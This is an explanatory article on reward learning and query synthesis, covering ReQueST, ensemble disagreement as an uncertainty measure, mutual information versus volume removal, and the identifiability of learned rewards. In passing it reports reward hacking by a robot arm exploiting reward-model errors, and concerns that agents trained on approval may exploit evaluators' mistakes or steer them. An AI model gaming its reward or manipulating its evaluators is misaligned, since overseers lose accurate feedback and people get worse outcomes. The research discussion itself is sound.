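# Query synthesis for learning human reward functions from model disagreement

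## What it means to learn a reward function by asking people

Query synthesis is a machine-learning technique for deciding what to ask a person. It is used in reward learning, where engineers train a second program to predict the first program's objective from people's judgements of behaviour, rather than writing the objective themselves. Those judgements take time and money, so it matters which behaviour people are shown. Most reward-learning systems show them recordings of what the program has already done, while query synthesis shows them hypothetical behaviour composed in a simulation.

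### The vocabulary, on a small map

Reinforcement learning trains an *agent*, a program that acts, with numerical rewards. At each step the agent's surroundings are in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, and a new state follows. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), which introduced the query-synthesis method ReQueST, includes a simple example on a square map with its lower left corner at (0, 0) and its upper right corner at (1, 1). The state is the agent's position. An action is a move less than 0.01 long, so a straight run between these corners takes more than 140 steps, and the agent has at most 1,000. A goal region lies towards the lower left and a trap region towards the upper right. The agent starts at (0, 0), close to the goal.

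One step of behaviour (a state, an action and the next state) is a *transition*, and a sequence of transitions is a *trajectory*. A *reward function* is a rule that gives a number to each thing the agent does, higher for what the person wants more. On the map the number is 1 in the goal region, −10 in the trap and 0 anywhere else. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and chance may play a part in it. Training looks for a policy whose trajectories collect as much reward as possible on average. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the total for a trajectory τ of H steps as

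$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h),$$

where s and a are the state and action at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. (Other authors let the reward depend on the next state as well, which suits the map, where the landing place is what counts.) With γ at 1, a trajectory that crosses blank map and stops on its first step into the goal totals 1. One that stops on its first step into the trap totals −10.

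An agent may start out not knowing where its actions lead or what the person wants. A *dynamics model* learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. A *reward model*, usually a neural network, learns to predict the reward a person would give. Keeping the two separate is useful because a dynamics model can predict perfectly that a step will carry the agent into the trap, yet contain no information about whether the person would object.

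### Why not write the reward down

On the map, a programmer could write the reward function in one line. A reward function for driving is harder to write, because the designer has to measure many things and combine them into a single number. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. The paper also tests reward functions from published research on self-driving cars by comparing a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway with one in which the car stays parked. Presumably nobody would choose the crash, but of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash the higher total.

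A sensible designer can easily end up with such a reward function, for example by giving 1 point for every 100 metres of progress and taking off 50 for a collision. A car that crashes 10 kilometres into a 20-kilometre trip then scores 100 − 50 = 50 points, while the parked car scores 0. Raising the penalty fixes this pair of trips, but somebody still has to decide how large a risk of crashing is acceptable for the sake of arriving. The other two reward functions failed on this too. Knox and colleagues estimate that none of the nine required safer driving than that of a drunk American of 16 or 17, though one was for a racing game, where that may be acceptable. All eight research teams that described their design process to them had used trial and error.

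Reward functions are still hard to design by hand. *RDA* (2026), a system in which a vision-language model drafts the reward functions, is motivated by the claim that manual design is slow and brittle. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) lists redundant terms and a mismatch with people's preferences among the recurring failures.

Reward learning relies on the fact that people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. It is unclear what function of the robot's sensors would capture success, but anyone can judge the result by looking at it. One could also infer the reward from people's demonstrations of the task. That requires someone who can do the task well, which is difficult when the robot has many joints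 and a body unlike a human's. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the resulting agent struggles to outperform its teacher. They also report concerns that an agent trained on people's approval may exploit their errors or influence them towards answers that are easier to satisfy. Choosing better questions does not remove these serious concerns.

### What a person is asked to do

A *query* is a trajectory, or a pair of trajectories, that a person labels or compares. The answer can take several forms.

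- Labels per transition: the person gives every step a reward, −10 for a step into the trap and so on, and the reward model learns to predict these numbers.
- Comparisons: the person watches two trajectories and picks the better one.
- Reward curves, or reward sketches: the person draws a line over the course of a video, high where things go well and low where they go badly.

Kaufmann and colleagues describe a good many more, among them corrections, emergency stops and plain language.

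Comparisons need an extra piece of machinery, because a choice between two clips contains no number for a reward model to copy. The usual bridge is a formula for the probability that a person prefers trajectory 1, with total reward R₁, to trajectory 2, with total reward R₂:

$$\text{Prob}(1 \text{ over } 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

Equal totals give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 11 (the goal against the trap) gives near certainty. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the clips lasted one to two seconds and people took three to five seconds on average to answer.

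Having people draw a curve of progress over a video yields far more numbers per minute. *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) reports that one annotator can cover hundreds of frames in a minute. The annotators agreed well on which moments of an episode were better than others but often disagreed on the overall scale, so the researchers trained the reward model on the ordering of frames rather than the heights of the curves. They also say that the method suits some tasks badly. Walking, for instance, is repetitive, so it is hard to say what a curve of progress should look like.

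### Where queries come from

Most systems in Kaufmann and colleagues' survey get their trajectories by rolling out the agent's current policy, which means letting the agent act on it and recording the result. People judge the recordings, and their answers change the reward model. The new reward model then changes the policy, so the next rollouts look different.

Rollouts are useful because a policy in training drifts towards whatever the reward model overrates, which puts the model's mistakes in front of people. The resulting behaviour, which scores high on the reward model and low on what the person wants, is called *reward hacking*. Cabi and colleagues often saw it on their robot arm in early rounds of training. They had an annotator draw new curves over the episodes where it happened. Two or three rounds of this were typically enough, but the arm had to act on the reward model's mistakes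 before the annotator could correct them.

A system can also select its queries from an existing pool of recordings. Cabi and colleagues kept over 400 hours of video from human operators, scripted and random motion, and trained policies, and chose episodes from it for people to annotate. Christiano and colleagues sampled many pairs of clips and showed people the pairs on which several reward models, trained on the same set of answers, disagreed most. Their clips came from rollouts of the current policy, so their system both generated new clips and selected among them.

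Query synthesis constructs the query from scratch. Starting from some state, a computer can choose an action, use a dynamics model to predict the next state, and repeat until it has a trajectory that no agent ever performed. It can then change the actions to make the trajectory more useful to ask about. Researchers use the term "synthesis" loosely, and Kaufmann and colleagues also write of synthesising queries from stored trajectories, which in the stricter sense is selection.

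Suppose the agent starts at (0, 0) on the map and takes 1,000 steps of length 0.01, each in a new random direction. It will typically end up about 0.01 × √1000 ≈ 0.32 from where it started. The upper right quarter of the map begins 0.71 away, and fewer than one walk in a hundred ends that far out. Training makes a visit even less likely, because the goal is next to the start. The agent finds the goal almost at once, and training then strengthens whatever behaviour leads back there. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, give this as the reason why earlier methods are unlikely to learn about the trap. However many of these rollouts people label, and however accurately, they will give ones and zeros and hardly ever a −10.

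A pool of recordings does not help if the recorded agents all started from the same corner. Several reward models may disagree widely about the upper right of the map, but there is no clip of that area to show anyone. Sending the agent into the trap would produce one. This is harmless on a map, but *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that would have to drive off a cliff before the training data contained any sign that cliffs are bad.

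The gap does little harm as long as the agent starts at the lower left, so Leike and Reddy test the agent from (1, 1), where it must go around the trap to reach the goal. This change is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations seen in training and those met in use. It moves the agent from the best-labelled part of the map to the part with no labels.

Synthesized queries can include places the agent has never been. The computer can compose a run through the upper right that crosses the edge of the trap, and the person watching can mark the crossing −10 without the agent having moved. Nothing in the system has to represent the place as bad beforehand, because composing the run only requires predicting positions. The dynamics model does have to be roughly right about such places, even where the recorded behaviour hardly covers them.

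### ReQueST in three steps

Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan, Sergey Levine, Shane Legg and Jan Leike posted ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation) in December 2019, and the conference version, *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, followed in July 2020. In the first step, the system learns a generative model from recorded behaviour, which may be random motion or an expert's safe demonstrations. This model has two parts, a model of initial states and a dynamics model that predicts what happens afterwards. In the second step, the system works inside the generative model, using gradient descent to compose trajectories whose labels are likely to be most informative. One measure of this is disagreement between reward models. A person labels each transition with a reward, the reward model trains on the labels, and the cycle repeats until the person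 is satisfied with the reward model. An agent acts in the real environment only in the third step, when it plans by using the dynamics model to predict where possible actions lead and the reward model to score the outcomes.

Two details of the original experiments affect how far their results generalize. On the map, the authors programmed the dynamics themselves and skipped the first step, which let them study the choice of questions without errors from a learned simulation. And a synthetic oracle, a program standing in for the person, supplied every label, according to the notes to the authors' published code, *ReQueST*. Rahtz and colleagues later ran the method with paid contractors, who recorded the behaviour for the dynamics model and drew reward curves over the imagined trajectories.

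## Why answers leave an objective ambiguous, and what a question can settle

Suppose a person correctly labels every rollout that an agent starting at (0, 0) on the map is likely to produce. A reward function with a −10 trap in the upper right would fit those labels perfectly, as would one with nothing there or one with a second goal there worth 1,000. The *ambiguity* about what the person wants is the set of all reward functions that fit the answers so far, and a useful question makes this set smaller.

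The set does not have to shrink to a single reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats a source of data as a function f that turns a reward function into answers. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of this data can separate R₁ from R₂, but this does no harm if both lead to the same result in use, such as the same best policy. On the map, engineers could leave the upper right unresolved if the agent always started beside the goal, but not if it might start at (1, 1).

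### The trolley example

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* illustrates ambiguity with the trolley problem, a thought experiment from moral philosophy. A train is running towards people on its track, and the driver can divert it to another track, which may have people on it too. A consequentialist wants the driver to harm as few people as possible. A deontologist, in this example, objects to harming someone by diverting the train, even to save a larger number. Their reward functions favour the following choices:

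- If the other track is empty, both favour diverting the train.
- If the current track is empty, or has fewer people on it than the other, both favour staying on course.
- If the current track has more people on it than the other, and the other is not empty, the consequentialist favours diverting and the deontologist favours staying.

With zero to five people on each track, there are 36 combinations. The two reward functions agree on 21 and conflict on 10. The other 5 are ties, where the consequentialist is indifferent because both tracks have the same number of people. In the paper's example, the two functions agree in every situation that comes up often in training, so a person could label thousands of these situations and both functions would still fit every label. Query synthesis can instead ask about a case with five people on the current track and one on the other. The paper gives this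 as an illustration and does not report an experiment on it.

### Counting what an answer yields

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If the possible answers to a question have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty about the answer, or *entropy*, is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. Suppose the person is equally likely to be a consequentialist or a deontologist, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. A question about a case on which the two agree yields 0 bits, because both would give the same answer. If the person answers reliably, a question about a case on which they conflict yields 1 bit, because the answer rules out one of the two hypotheses.

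If the judge gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, an answer of "divert" raises the probability of a consequentialist from 50% to 90%. This leaves about 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty, so the answer yields about 0.53 bits. Asking again helps if the errors are independent. Two matching answers raise the probability to about 99%, but 18% of the time the answers conflict and cancel out. On average, the two answers together yield 0.74 bits, so the second adds only 0.21.

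Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) point out in *APReL*, which describes their software library for this kind of learning, that comparing two trajectories yields at most 1 bit of information. Identifying one of a million equally likely reward functions therefore takes at least 20 comparisons. Labelling a single step "good", "unsafe" or "neutral" can yield up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. Labelling every step of a trajectory can yield more, but neighbouring steps often get the same label, and the repeated labels then add little.

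### What an answer is worth to the agent

Bits count how far an answer narrows down the reward function, which is different from how much it helps the agent. The ideal criterion for choosing a query is its *value of information*, the expected gain in the agent's later performance from having the answer:

$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}[\text{performance after learning the answer}] - \text{performance without it}.$$

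Suppose an agent can take a direct route to its goal or a slower detour. The direct route earns 1 if it is clear and −10 if it has a trap, while the detour always earns 0.8. If the chance of a trap is one half, the direct route earns −4.5 on average, so the agent should take the detour. A reliable answer about the trap would let the agent take the direct route whenever it is clear, which is half the time, and raise its average from 0.8 to 0.9. The answer is worth 0.1 and carries 1 bit of information.

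If the chance of a trap is only 1%, the agent should go straight, which gives an average of 0.89. A reliable answer raises the average to 0.998 because the agent can avoid the trap when there is one. This gain of 0.108 is slightly larger than in the first case, although the answer carries only about 0.08 bits. If the agent always starts next to the goal, neither answer raises the average.

ReQueST cannot calculate the value of information because it does not assume any knowledge of the environment where the agent will eventually work. Even with that knowledge, the calculation would be intractable. For each candidate trajectory, it would require retraining the reward model on every possible set of labels, finding the best policy for each resulting model, and averaging that policy's performance over all the trajectories it might produce. A ten-step trajectory with three possible labels per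 step has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sets of labels. ReQueST instead uses proxies that are easier to compute, such as the disagreement between several reward models, which can be used to estimate how much an answer would reveal.

### Volume removal and mutual information

Researchers who teach robots by comparisons have mostly chosen questions by how far the answer would narrow the set of possible reward functions, ignoring the agent's later performance. They usually assume that the reward for a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum of known features, R(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ). For a car, the features might be its speed and its distance from other cars. Each possible list of weights w is then a hypothesis about the person. The system gives each hypothesis a probability, and after each answer multiplies it by the chance that a person with those weights would have answered that way.

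Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, choose the query that removes the most volume from the space of hypotheses. For a comparison between trajectories A and B, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, write this as

$$\max_{A,\,B}\ \min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}_w[1 - p(A \mid w)],\ \mathbb{E}_w[1 - p(B \mid w)]\,\big\},$$

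where p(A | w) is the probability that a person with weights w picks A. The probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to 1 before the answer. If the person picks A, the multiplication reduces their sum to the average of p(A | w), and the shortfall from 1 is the volume removed. Taking the minimum guards against the less helpful answer.

The two shortfalls always add up to 1, so no query can guarantee the removal of more than half the volume. Any query reaches that maximum if its two answers are equally likely overall. This happens when half the hypotheses predict A and half predict B, as the designer wants, but also when every hypothesis gives both answers equal probability. For example, if the system shows a person the same trajectory twice, p(A | w) is one half for every w, so the query gets the highest possible score even though the answer reveals nothing about w.

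Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a query made up of identical trajectories is always optimal under volume removal. They thought the method had worked in practice only because the optimiser tended to get stuck on other queries that were only locally optimal. A milder form of the problem is more likely. If a robot could reach for a plate at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, volume removal may lead it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. This question splits the hypotheses in half, but nobody can see the difference between the two speeds.

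Their alternative is *mutual information*, the expected number of bits that the answer q yields about w. One way to write it is

$$I(w; q) = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_w[H(q \mid w)].$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer before the system asks the question. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the system knew the person's weights, because the person might hesitate or make mistakes. Volume removal rewards questions that the person would answer at random, and subtracting the second term removes that reward. For identical trajectories, the result is 1 − 1 = 0, the lowest possible score.

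In the trolley example, with both hypotheses equally likely, the two criteria give these scores:

| Question | Volume removed | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| The hypotheses agree, reliable judge | 0 | 0 bits |
| The hypotheses conflict, reliable judge | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| The hypotheses conflict, judge errs 10% of the time | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |
| Equal numbers on both tracks, reliable judge | 0.25 | 0.31 bits |
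| The same clip twice | 0.5 | 0 bits |

When the numbers are equal, a deontologist always says "stay" and a consequentialist picks at random. An answer of "divert" would therefore show that the respondent is a consequentialist, while "stay" would only make it more likely that the respondent is a deontologist.

Bıyık and colleagues compared mutual information with volume removal in four simulated tasks, using 100 randomly drawn sets of weights and simulated answers. Mutual information led to faster learning in all four. They then had 15 people compare trajectories in two of the simulations (driving a car and tossing an object into baskets) and 12 people do so with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order and without knowing which method produced which question. People found the mutual-information questions easier in all three tasks, and volume removal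 produced several pairs that they could not tell apart. In the two simulations, people also preferred the behaviour learned from their answers to the mutual-information questions. The studies are small, but their results support the mathematics well.

The method also has a natural stopping rule. If each question carries a penalty for the time it takes to answer, the system subtracts that penalty from the expected information and stops once even the best question scores below zero. To set the penalty, someone still has to decide how many seconds of a person's time one bit of information is worth.

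Both criteria evaluate only the next question, because finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable. Even composing queries one at a time is slow. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) note that participants in an earlier study complained about the wait, so they compose queries in batches instead. The highest-scoring queries in a batch tend to be near-duplicates, and once the person has answered one, the others add little information. They therefore select queries for variety as well as information.

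### Asking people to compare reward functions

The designer can also shrink the set by choosing between reward functions instead of trajectories, as Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) propose in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, Alice is writing a reward function for a program that buys flights. She likes low prices, but would pay $5 extra to avoid a stop and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. She first penalizes only price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stop. She then adds a penalty for stops, the program picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job done. But she has forgotten about overnight flights, and the program buys one the next time it shops.

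An earlier method, inverse reward design, treats Alice's reward function only as evidence that the resulting behaviour was good in the situation where she wrote it. This is wise, but it shows only that she considered the $7 flight the best of those on offer, not how she ranks the rest. The active version offers her two reward functions that both ignore stops but weigh price against overnight travel differently. One leads to a $6 flight and the other to an $8 flight. Alice picks the one that leads to the $8 flight, and the system infers that she would pay to avoid flying overnight.

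The gain comes from making the designer judge options that she would never have chosen freely. A perfectly rational designer who picks the best of ten candidate reward functions can give only ten different answers, which provide at most 3.3 bits of information. A series of pairwise choices can reveal the full ranking, which has 10! possibilities and provides up to 21.8 bits. Mindermann and colleagues use mutual information to choose each set of options. In their flight-shopping simulation, with a million candidate reward functions, this method clearly outperformed both randomly chosen questions and ordinary inverse reward design. However, the simulated designer followed exactly the formula that the system used to interpret her answers, so the experiments do not test what happens when a real person departs from it.

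### What more questions cannot settle

Some ambiguity survives any number of questions, because different reward functions lead to exactly the same answers. Suppose a person compares trajectories of equal length, and add a constant c to the reward for every step. Without discounting, both totals rise by cH, where H is now the number of steps, and the constant cancels out:

$$\frac{e^{R_1 + cH}}{e^{R_1 + cH} + e^{R_2 + cH}} = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

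*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) deals with an added constant by setting the reward at one arbitrary point to zero. The system scores whole trajectories, so this doesn't change their ranking. But a constant added at every step can change the ranking if the agent controls how long a run lasts. Suppose a run on the map ends when the agent reaches the goal, and the learned reward is 0.01 too high at every step. Reaching the goal in 100 steps then earns 2 (1 for the goal and 1 from the error), while staying away for all 1,000 steps earns 10.

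If the judge never makes mistakes, comparisons also can't determine the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward changes no answers. Bıyık and Sadigh limit the size of the weights for this reason. The relative sizes of the rewards may be undetermined too. If every run on the map ends at the first goal or trap, the possible totals are 1, 0 and −10, and a perfect judge would rank them the same way if the trap were worth −1,000. This difference matters if the agent's moves have random effects and the agent must choose how close to the trap to pass.

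A judge who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does, because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart the rewards of two trajectories are. According to the usual formula for comparisons, people pick the better trajectory about 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1 and about 88% of the time if it is higher by 2. This inference depends heavily on the formula being right. If the engineers don't know how error-prone the judge is, they still can't determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling the rewards has the same effect on the answers as making the judge more consistent.

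A third kind of ambiguity comes from *potential shaping*, which changes the reward function to

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where Φ gives a number to each state s and s′ is the next state. If Φ is higher closer to the goal, the agent earns something for approaching and, broadly, loses it again for retreating. Most of these terms cancel along a trajectory. After n steps the total has changed by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), and if γ is below 1 and the run goes on for ever, only the part that depends on the starting state remains. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping never changes which policy is best. They also proved that, apart from positive rescaling, it is the only change with this guarantee unless one knows more about the environment. An engineer who only wants a good policy can therefore usually live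 with it.

Skalse and colleagues worked out what each kind of data leaves open even in unlimited amounts:

| Data | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Exact totals for full trajectories | Shaping with Φ = 0 at every starting state |
| Comparisons of full trajectories, with mistakes that follow the usual formula | Shaping with the same Φ at every starting state |
| Comparisons of full trajectories, without mistakes | The same shaping, the scale and possibly more |
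| Comparisons of fragments of any length, with mistakes that follow the usual formula | Nothing about possible transitions |

(In endless runs with discounting, adding a constant to every reward is the same as shaping with a constant Φ.) The three kinds of data about full trajectories also do not determine the reward for any transition that the agent cannot reach from a starting state. With a limited number of rollouts, the reward is nearly as undetermined in reachable places that the agent almost never visits, such as the upper right of the map. Synthesised queries can supply this missing information, but they cannot determine an added constant or the reward's scale if the person still only compares trajectories of equal length.

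All these results assume that people answer as the system expects. If they do not, more answers can make the system more confident in the wrong reward function. Suppose the person in the trolley example is a consequentialist who dislikes pressing "divert" and says "stay" in 60% of the cases where the hypotheses conflict. The system assumes that the person makes independent mistakes 10% of the time, so each "stay" multiplies the odds of a deontologist by 9 and each "divert" divides them by 9. After 100 answers, 60 of them "stay", the odds are 9²⁰ to 1 in favour of the wrong hypothesis, which is more than a billion billion to 1. Choosing questions by mutual information does not prevent this, because it relies on the same model of the person. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of such errors to future work.

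### What direct labels settle

ReQueST's labels for single transitions avoid some of these limits. If the labels are accurate numbers, they fully determine the reward for each labelled transition, including its scale and any added constant, and rule out shaping. They do not determine the reward for unlabelled transitions, where the reward model has to generalise, and they do not protect against a judge with a consistent bias.

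Accurate numbers are also hard for people to give. Bıyık and Sadigh use comparisons because they think people cannot reliably put a number on a robot's action, and the annotators who drew reward curves for Cabi and colleagues often disagreed about the scale. ReQueST's experiments avoid this difficulty by asking only whether a transition is good, unsafe or neutral. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* assigns a fixed reward to each category in advance. The person can therefore label a step into the trap as unsafe, but the engineers decide whether "unsafe" means −10 or −1,000, and no label can correct that choice.

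## Disagreement between reward models as a measure of uncertainty

A reward model makes a prediction for every transition, including those unlike anything a person has labelled. Some of these predictions are little better than guesses, and a single model's output does not reliably show which ones. ReQueST therefore trains several reward models, called an *ensemble*, on the same labels and looks for transitions on which their predictions differ. The size of the difference is the models' *disagreement*.

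### ReQueST's ensemble

The ensemble in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* has four members. Each is a small neural network that takes a transition and gives probabilities for three labels: good, unsafe and neutral. The reward model averages the four sets of probabilities and turns the result into a number, using a fixed reward for each label:

$$\hat{R}(s,a,s') = \sum_{c} \bar{p}(c \mid s,a,s')\, R_c.$$

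Here p̄ is the average probability of label c and R_c is the reward for that label. The map's rewards for good, unsafe and neutral are 1, −10 and 0, so average probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% give a predicted reward of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The paper's car-racing game uses rewards of 10, −1 and 0 to keep the car from driving too cautiously. With those rewards, the same probabilities would give a predicted reward of 8.95.

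The four networks have the same design and train on all the labels. They differ only in their random seeds, which give them different starting weights. This can be enough to make them disagree, because a neural network can fit a limited set of labels in many ways. All four networks have to make similar predictions close to the labelled transitions, but their predictions can differ further away, where the labels constrain them less.

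Christiano and colleagues also gave each member a different sample of the data, a technique called *bootstrapping*. They drew answers at random from the full set, with replacement, until each sample was as large as the set. On average, each sample leaves out about 37% of the original answers. The ReQueST paper reports that different seeds worked well without bootstrapping.

Skipping bootstrapping has an advantage when some labels are rare. Suppose the person has labelled only one step into the trap. With bootstrapping, there is an 84% chance that at least one of the four ensemble members never sees that label, so the members might disagree about a place the person has already judged. But this disagreement would be useful if the label was a mistake, because it could prompt the system to ask again.

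### The disagreement score

ReQueST measures how far each member's probabilities are from the average with the *KL divergence*, which for two sets of probabilities p and q is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p(c) \ln \frac{p(c)}{q(c)}.$$

It is zero if p and q are identical, and large if p gives a high probability to something that is very unlikely under q. For a single transition, the disagreement d is the average of this quantity over the m members, where p_i is the set of probabilities from member i:

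$$d = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, \bar{p}).$$

The score for a whole trajectory, written J_u, is the average of d over the trajectory's transitions.

A short calculation shows what the score means. For a single transition, splitting the logarithm gives

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \sum_c p_i(c) \ln p_i(c) \;-\; \sum_c \Big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_i p_i(c)\Big] \ln \bar{p}(c).$$

The expression in square brackets is p̄(c), so the second sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the average. The first sum is minus the average entropy of the members. The disagreement is therefore

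$$H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_i H(p_i).$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits.

This is mutual information again, now between the person's label and the choice of member. Suppose one of the four members describes the person correctly, and each is equally likely to be that member. The mutual information is then how much the label would reveal, on average, about which member is correct. The paper lists mutual information among the alternatives it did not compare with its score, although the two are identical for a single transition.

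For a whole trajectory, the disagreement score is not identical to the information that the labels provide about which ensemble member is correct. If a trajectory consists of 50 nearly identical steps, the first label may show which members are right about all of them. The score does not account for this repetition because it treats each step separately and averages the results. With four members, labels for the whole trajectory can never provide more than ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats of information about which one is correct.

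### Three worked cases

The probabilities in this table are in the order good, unsafe, neutral, and the other figures are in nats.

| Case | Members' probabilities | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of the members | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unsure | Four give (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Confident but split | Two give (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), two give (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
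| Confident and united | Four give (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0 |

When the confident members split, two predict a reward of 0.4 and the other two predict −8.95. A label of "good" or "unsafe" would be strong evidence against one pair, so the step is worth asking about.

When all the members are unsure, the entropy is at its maximum but the disagreement is zero. That score is right if the step is so ambiguous that the person would label it at random, but wrong if the members are unsure only because nobody has labelled anything similar, since a label would then be very useful. The formula cannot distinguish these cases, and relies on different starting weights to make the members' predictions differ on unfamiliar steps.

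The case in which the models agree with high confidence is more dangerous. If the step is unsafe and its true reward is −10, but every model predicts 0.4, the disagreement is zero. A system that queries a human only where its models disagree will therefore not query this step.

Something similar happened on ReQueST's map. The first labels came from demonstrations that passed through neutral territory in the lower left and reached the goal slightly up and to the right. The reward model extrapolated that going even further in that direction was good. Its prediction was an average over four members, so most of them had probably made the same mistake. The simulated person corrected the mistake because ReQueST also requests labels for the transitions with the highest predicted rewards.

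The score also ignores how far apart the predicted rewards are. If two members give 90% to "good" and two give 90% to "neutral", the disagreement is again 0.46 nats, but the two pairs' predicted rewards differ by only 0.85, compared with 9.35 when the split is between "good" and "unsafe". A score based on the spread of predicted rewards would give priority to the possible trap.

### Query by committee

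The ReQueST paper describes its score as a form of uncertainty sampling. Uncertainty sampling usually asks about the example on which a single model is least confident, so it would pick the case where all the members of the ensemble are unsure. Asking about examples on which several models disagree is closer to *query by committee*, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky described in 1992.

This can save labels. Suppose, for example, that the agent moves along a line that is safe up to some boundary and unsafe beyond it. The boundary lies in the gap between the last position labeled safe and the first labeled unsafe. If a large committee of models fits these labels and its estimates of the boundary are spread evenly over the gap, the models disagree most at the midpoint, and a label there halves the gap. Ten such labels shrink the gap to 1/1024 of the line, whereas ten labels at random positions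 leave an average gap of one sixth of the line.

The reduction in queries depends on having a good committee of reward models. If every model puts a boundary in the reward function in the same wrong place, the models don't disagree about it, so the system won't generate queries to locate it.

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli applied the idea to trajectories in 2012, in a method called query by disagreement. Christiano and colleagues followed this approach closely but dropped several of its assumptions. Wilson and colleagues assumed that the reward was the distance from an unknown target policy, and that this policy was a linear function of hand-coded features. They also tested their method with simulated answers drawn from the same model it used to interpret them. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks and tested their system with real people.

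Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer use "disagreement" to mean a difference between the behaviours that two reward functions would produce, whereas in ReQueST it means a difference between several models' predictions about the same behaviour. Their method, which Bıyık and colleagues include in APReL, looks for two lists of reward weights that are both likely given the answers so far but disagree as much as possible. It then plans the best trajectory for each list, and the person compares the two.

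### Does disagreement track error?

Choosing questions by disagreement works well only if the models tend to disagree where they are wrong. The simplest test is whether it beats choosing questions at random.

Christiano and colleagues ran this comparison with an ensemble of three reward models. For every pair of clips they showed, they drew about ten candidate pairs. Each model predicted the probability that the first clip would be preferred, and the system kept the pairs with the highest variance in these predictions. Like ReQueST's score, the variance is zero if every model gives 50%. They compared this with random selection on simulated robots, with 700 simulated labels and five runs per task, and on Atari games, with 5,500 labels and three runs. They call their method a crude approximation and report that it worsened performance on some tasks. Gleave and Irving (2022) summarise the outcome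 in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* as an improvement in about three quarters of the tasks.

Disagreement offers little protection against bad labels. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested two reward-learning algorithms that chose their queries by disagreement, using two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs of each. Simulated teachers, some accurate and some with human-like flaws, answered the queries. Both algorithms learned fairly well when the labels were correct, but often did poorly when the teacher gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, or when the teacher's choices were random but favoured the better clip. This is unsurprising, because reward models trained on the same wrong label can all learn the same mistake.

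Gleave and Irving found no significant benefit from choosing by disagreement in a different setting, where they trained reward models on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Each model in the ensemble started as a copy of the same pre-trained language model, with 417 million parameters, and got a new, randomly initialised final layer. The system chose 4,096 comparisons from a training set of 92,858 by repeatedly drawing 16 at random and keeping the one that looked most informative. Over five runs, choosing by disagreement did not significantly outperform choosing at random, and neither did two alternatives, including ordinary uncertainty sampling. Gleave and Irving suspect that uncertainty sampling failed because it favours comparisons on which people's answers are close to random.

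The result on disagreement had several possible explanations. The ensemble might have been bad at locating its errors, or all the comparisons might have been about equally useful, in which case no method could have beaten random choice. To find out, Gleave and Irving trained a separate model on the full set of human answers and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from this model, so they could calculate exactly how wrong the ensembles were about each comparison.

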